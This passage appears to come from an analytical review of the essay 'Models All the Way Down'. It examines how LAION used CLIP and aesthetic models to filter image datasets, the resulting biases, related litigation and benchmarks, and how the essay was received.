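According to Schuhmann, LAION gave the subsets to the CompVis research group, which used the one with a threshold of 5 to train Stable Diffusion V1. Buschek and Thorp emphasise Midjourney instead. They write that it fine-tuned its model on the same 600 million pairs to make the results more appealing, but cite no source.

The best evidence on Midjourney comes from a lawsuit by artists against several makers of image generators. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, who in February 2022 named "open ones like laion" among the company's data sources. It also quotes a moderator of Midjourney's Discord server, who wrote in March 2023 that Midjourney was trained on "a subset of Laion5b". Another moderator said two test modes, available from October 2022, contained "a little bit" of Stable Diffusion.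 If so, LAION-Aesthetics probably influenced those modes indirectly.

Midjourney has since confirmed part of this. In *Andersen et al. v. Stability AI Ltd., et al* (Saveri and Dunning, 2025), a joint letter, lawyers for the artists and for Midjourney dispute how much the company must disclose about its filters. The artists' lawyers quote Midjourney's answer that it filtered LAION-400M and LAION-5B to prepare "a dataset of desirable images", and cite internal documents about separate filters for pretraining and fine-tuning version 5. The public copy of the letter blacks out most descriptions of the filters and doesn't mention LAION-Aesthetics, so it doesn't show whether Midjourney used LAION's scores or built its own filter.

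Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), which California law requires, lists human ratings and the removal of "low quality images" but names no dataset. The essay is therefore right that Midjourney selected LAION images for some kind of quality, but its claim about the 600 million pairs remains unconfirmed.

The lawsuit may eventually settle the question. In its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to make Midjourney hand over training data that did not come from LAION, but the datasets Midjourney derived from LAION remain open to examination. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), a hearing is now scheduled for 29 September 2027 to consider whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether the judge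 can decide it without a trial.

The makers of the newest commercial generators disclose so little that it is hard to tell whether their models depend on the predictor. Stability AI's 2024 description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". Researchers have used the predictor more openly. Taylor and colleagues cite projects from 2023 and 2024 that fine-tuned generators on the 6.5 subset or built new datasets from it, and the developers of the generator PixArt-Σ used the predictor to select images from an internal collection. Other researchers use it to score generated images. One study of attacks on image generators measured the damage partly by the share of generated images that still scored above 6.5. The predictor can therefore affect how researchers judge a generator that never trained on LAION's data.

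## The argument that models build the datasets that train other models, and how it was received

Trained models produced both the similarity scores and the aesthetic scores that LAION used. Buschek and Thorp draw a general conclusion from this, that there is "a circularity inherent to the authoring of AI training sets". Their argument has three steps:

1. Training sets are now so large that their makers have to use models to select the contents.
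2. Those models learned from training sets that algorithms had also selected.
3. The omissions and biases of the earlier models and sets therefore carry over into the new set, and into the models that train on it.

LAION had already accepted part of this argument. Schuhmann and colleagues write that by filtering with CLIP "we also incur its flaws and model biases", and that both are hard to assess because OpenAI's training set is closed. The essay goes further and claims that the problem is unavoidable and several layers deep.

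### Do large datasets need models to select them?

*DataComp* offers a direct test because it kept the training method fixed and changed only the filter. The table shows how new CLIP models scored when trained on the pairs each filter kept from a pool of 1.28 billion. Retrieval tests mostly measure how well a model finds the picture that goes with a text, or the reverse.

| Filter | ImageNet accuracy | Retrieval score | Average of 38 tests |
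|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.7 |
| English captions, minimum caption length and image size | 51.6 | 48.0 | 45.8 |
| English captions containing ImageNet category names | 56.1 | 35.2 | 46.6 |
| LAION's filter for English pairs | 55.3 | 49.5 | 50.1 |
| Top 30 percent by CLIP score | 57.8 | 46.6 | 52.9 |
| Top 30 percent by CLIP score, and similar to ImageNet pictures | 63.1 | 49.8 | 53.7 |

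A dataset maker could therefore use simple rules, with some loss of accuracy. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2024) also describes MetaCLIP, a dataset whose makers selected image-text pairs by keyword and then balanced the results. A large model trained on it reached 80.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet.

The essay's word "necessarily" is only slightly too strong. Even the simple rules in the table relied on a trained language detector, and *DataComp*'s researchers had already run classifiers for explicit content over the whole pool. Developers also have a good reason to filter by CLIP score, because it gives better results.

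### Two loops in LAION's data

LAION's detector for "unsafe" images is an example of a model trained on data that another model helped select. LAION had used CLIP to select the images in LAION-400M. To train the detector, it searched that set for pictures whose CLIP embeddings were close to those of keywords for five categories: "neutral", "drawing", "porn", "hentai" and "sexy". Images from two outside collections brought the training set to about 682,000. The detector's only input is a picture's CLIP embedding. LAION ran the detector over LAION-5B, and it flagged 3 percent of the images.

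The detector depends on CLIP for its pool of pictures, its choice of training examples and the embeddings it takes as input. If CLIP's embeddings for some kind of explicit picture are far from those for the keywords, the search will find few examples and the detector will probably miss such pictures.

The loop continued outside LAION. *DataComp*'s researchers trained an image classifier on LAION's examples, again using CLIP embeddings, and checked it against a commercial classifier from Google. The classifier and a text filter together cut their pool from 16.8 billion pairs to 13.6 billion.

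Schuhmann and colleagues report that an earlier version of the detector, built without CLIP, caught 96.45 percent of unsafe test images and wrongly flagged 7.96 percent of safe ones. The released version flagged only 3 percent of ordinary web images in total, so its false alarm rate on them must be lower.

LAION also trained its watermark detector partly on examples it found by searching CLIP embeddings, in this case those of LAION-5B itself. Buschek and Thorp treat the detector's scores as LAION's answer to who owns the images, but it is a weak answer because many copyrighted pictures have no watermark. Hong and colleagues found unwatermarked thumbnails from stock-photo agencies in a similar dataset.

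The essay also accuses LAION of avoiding responsibility by calling the detectors imperfect and telling users to apply them "responsibly" without saying how. The accusation is mostly fair. The paper does ask developers to state which subsets and tags they used, but that is advice on reporting, not on how to apply the detectors. An appendix also contradicts the warning about imperfect detectors by claiming that the tags give confidence that a generator trained on the data "will not result in unexpectedly unsafe images".

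In the other loop, generated pictures helped to select training data for a generator. According to the essay, an early version of Stable Diffusion made some of the pictures in Simulacra, one of the aesthetic predictor's three training collections. People rated the collection's pictures, the predictor learned from the ratings, and CompVis trained Stable Diffusion V1 on images that the predictor had scored highly. Schuhmann and colleagues list 1,336,000 training steps for Stable Diffusion, and about two-thirds of them (905,000) used an aesthetic subset. This loop is looser than the detector's because the Simulacra pictures affected only how the predictor scored other images, and Stable Diffusion did not train on them as part of this process.

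Both loops lead back to CLIP. Hong and colleagues report that OpenAI used 500,000 web queries to assemble CLIP's undisclosed training set. The essay's phrase "algorithmically curated" could describe the use of a query list, but using one isn't evidence that another model chose CLIP's data, so the stack may be only two or three models deep.

### People at the bottom of the stack

The essay's title plays on "turtles all the way down", an old joke in which the world rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on forever. The title is not literally true, because the chain of models and data behind LAION-5B soon leads back to people. Volunteers inspected the CLIP thresholds, Discord users and photographers rated pictures, and website owners wrote alt text.

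The essay's own example of the stack also leads back to human judgments. Buschek and Thorp write that a neural network called ResNet50 set the "gold standard" for ImageNet in 2020. But as Fang and colleagues explain, ImageNet's makers used people to label or filter its pictures. A network's score on ImageNet gives other networks a result to beat, but the network doesn't supply the correct answers. ResNet is also older than the essay implies, since its makers published it at a conference in 2016.

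ResNet-50 did help to create a different test, ImageNet-A, whose makers picked photographs that the network got wrong. LAION's models did unusually badly on it. The largest CLIP model that LAION trained on LAION-400M scored 46.5 percent, against 70.8 percent for OpenAI's equivalent. Schuhmann and colleagues could not explain the gap and doubted that progress on ImageNet-A would carry over to other pictures. ResNet-50's errors thus became part of a benchmark, much as the essay describes, but the essay names a different benchmark.

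In his note on the essay, Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, suggested a good reply to the objection about people. When software does nearly all the selecting, he wrote, "any human intervention is greatly magnified", along with its biases. For example, whoever chose the keywords for the "unsafe" detector influenced the scores of 5.85 billion pairs and, through *DataComp*, the removal of pairs from another pool of 16.8 billion. Users of either dataset would know of that choice only if they read a technical appendix. This version of the argument is easier to defend than the claim that there is an endless stack of models, and it better fits the essay's chapter on aesthetic ratings.

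### Whom CLIP filtering leaves out

Hong and colleagues tested whether a filter's biases carry over into the dataset it selects. They took 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool, *DataComp*'s collection, and kept the 30 percent with the highest CLIP scores. Then they compared the share of each kind of pair that survived. CommonPool doesn't record who appears in a picture, so they searched captions for identity words and ran Amazon's face-analysis software on a sample. The software's labels for sex and age are guesses from appearance.

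| Kind of pair | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| English captions | 48% |
| Captions with "woman" or "women" | 61% |
| Faces classified as women aged 40–49 | 20% |
| Faces classified as men aged 40–49 | 28% |
| Stock-photo sites | 65% |
| Social networks | 15% |

Among pictures with a single face, those classified as male outnumbered those classified as female by 42 percent before filtering and by 64 percent afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", in which a group that was already less common becomes rarer. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than those with most other identity words.

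Some of Hong and colleagues' results are less clear than this suggests. The lowest pass rates for identity words were around 30 percent, which is well below the average for English captions but close to the average for the whole pool. "Christian" also had one of the lowest rates. The pattern does not hold for race. When they grouped faces using CLIP embeddings, the faces grouped as white made up two-thirds of the sample but passed less often than those grouped as Black or Latino. Earlier research had found that CLIP was more likely to misclassify Black people as non-human, so knowing how CLIP's labels are biased isn't enough to predict which pictures a CLIP filter will remove.

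Hong and colleagues also conclude that the filter favours Western countries, though language probably explains much of this. Among the countries they compared, based on where websites were hosted, India had the highest pass rate (43 percent) and Japan the lowest (10 percent). When they looked only at English captions, the gap between Western and other countries shrank and sometimes disappeared. English made up about 36 percent of their language sample before filtering and, based on its pass rate, roughly 57 percent afterwards. They apply this finding to LAION-5B's multilingual part, but the figures don't apply directly because LAION filtered that part with a multilingual version of CLIP.

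The study shows that CLIP filtering changes who is in a dataset, but not whether CLIP scores otherwise identical image-caption pairs differently because of who is in them. As Hong and colleagues acknowledge, some groups may appear more often on sites with careful alt text. Changing one identity word in a caption and rescoring the pair would help separate these explanations. Hong and colleagues also trained no models on the filtered data, so the last part of the essay's argument, that the biases continue into new models, needs other evidence.

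Most interestingly, Buschek and Thorp suggest that CLIP may favour image-text pairs like those in its own training set, so that filtering with it partly reproduces OpenAI's unreleased collection. This would be a strong form of circularity, but only OpenAI has the data to check it.

### Better filters and what benchmarks measure

A model trained on CLIP-filtered data can outperform CLIP, which suggests that faults do not simply accumulate from one model to the next. *DataComp*'s best filter, which used CLIP, produced a set of 1.4 billion pairs and a model that scored 79.2 percent on ImageNet, compared with 75.5 percent for OpenAI's CLIP. An earlier model trained on LAION's English pairs, also filtered with CLIP, had scored 73.1 percent with the same computing budget as OpenAI's.

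Fang and colleagues improved on this by training a model specifically to filter. They started from OpenAI's CLIP and trained it further on 357 million pairs whose captions people had verified, then on ImageNet and two sets of captioned photographs. They used this filter to select about 2 billion pairs from CommonPool. A new model trained on those pairs reached 81.4 percent with the same computing budget as before.

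They had also hoped to use each better model to filter data for the next. This didn't work, because a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well it filtered. One model that scored about 30 percent lower than OpenAI's on ImageNet filtered just as well.

The quality of the filter's training data had more effect. Fang and colleagues trained filters on 10 million carefully selected pairs, replacing more and more of them with raw web data. The filters' ImageNet scores declined gradually, but their usefulness as filters fell as soon as a small part of the data was raw, and the sets they selected were soon little better than unfiltered ones. This supports Buschek and Thorp's worry about faults in earlier training sets. It also suggests having people check the filter's training data as a remedy, since a limited amount of checking there can affect billions of selections.

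None of these scores measures who is missing from a dataset. Buschek and Thorp ask whether curation by statistics measures the quality of data, the success of a model against a benchmark, or "the benchmark itself". The question is reasonable, because gains on ImageNet were not always matched on other tests. *DataComp*'s best filter selected pictures similar to those in ImageNet, and Fang and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet directly. In a smaller experiment, the extra training on ImageNet and the two photograph sets raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.4 points but the average over 38 tests by only 1 point. In the table of filters above, keeping English captions that contained ImageNet category names raised ImageNet accuracy by about 10 points but lowered the retrieval score by nearly 7.

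*DataComp* also reports separate fairness tests, which found demographic biases in how its models classified faces. The average used to rank filters did not include those tests.

Developers now also use models to write training data. *DataComp* proposed machine-written captions as a next step in 2023, and Stability AI listed synthetic data among the sources for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large in 2024. A captioning model can replace useless alt text, but its mistakes then enter the captions, and changing the filtering threshold won't remove them.

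### The case for open datasets

Buschek and Thorp end by calling for transparency, and they credit LAION with publishing its data. They wrongly add that LAION is "alone" in the field in doing so. Schuhmann and colleagues list seven earlier public sets of captioned images, the largest with 100 million pairs, and the Korean company Kakao Brain released COYO-700M in 2022. LAION-5B stood out for its scale, since its English part alone was more than 20 times the size of the largest set on that list.

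The essay also misdates CommonPool, saying that LAION released it "in the meantime", while LAION-5B was offline. CommonPool came out in April 2023, eight months before LAION-5B was withdrawn. The *DataComp* paper has 34 authors, only five of whom gave LAION as an affiliation.

Because of this mistake, Buschek and Thorp miss CommonPool's value for their argument. They present it as another dataset like LAION-5B, with 12.8 billion pairs "curated by statistics". Its makers used classifiers to remove explicit material, but they published the CLIP scores without removing low-scoring pairs. Researchers can therefore examine the pairs that a CLIP filter would discard, which they can't do with LAION-5B. Hong and colleagues' audit depended on access to these pairs.

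If a company keeps a filter's training data private, outsiders cannot fully inspect the filter, even when the dataset it selected is public. Fang and colleagues avoided this problem by training a filter from scratch on three public collections. Their filter selected better training data than the OpenAI model that LAION had used. A developer could now build a large image dataset and let outsiders inspect both the data and the filter.

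Openness also has drawbacks, as the abuse images in LAION-5B showed. Hong and colleagues support public release but want stronger safeguards, including licences that restrict harmful uses. They point out that warnings against commercial use did not keep LAION's data, or OpenAI's CLIP, out of products with millions of users.

### Reception

Most published responses to the essay were short and favourable. Open Future, a European digital policy think tank, quoted the essay's passage on circularity to support its campaign for dataset transparency under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A summary would not be enough for an investigation like this one, which needed the score of every image-text pair.

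Downes stressed that the analysis was possible only because LAION's data was open. FlowingData, a site about data visualisation, recommended the essay to readers who found similar articles "too handwavy". Conffab, a site for web professionals, called it a "strong but non technical introduction".

Others drew different lessons from the essay. In *POST: Models All The Way Down*, written for librarians in the digital humanities, dh+lib's editors saw evidence of a "lack of care and responsibility" in how people curate datasets. Their criticism is harsher than that of Buschek and Thorp, who mostly blame scale and method. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' effects on human rights, reprinted excerpts under a headline about child sexual abuse material and left out the circularity argument.

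Waag, a Dutch institute for technology and society, also marks the essay "Essential" in a collection of learning resources and suggests using it to explain to clients why image generators produce stereotypes. In its summary, Waag generalizes the argument to claim that every model is trained on a dataset made by earlier models, but the evidence doesn't support this even for CLIP.

There is little sign of scholarly debate about the essay. Taylor and colleagues' 2026 audit of the aesthetic predictor covers much of the same material but doesn't list the essay in its references. There is no known public reply from LAION or detailed criticism of the essay. Knowing Machines' *Publications* page lists two prizes for another of the project's works, *Calculating Empires*, and none for "Models All the Way Down".
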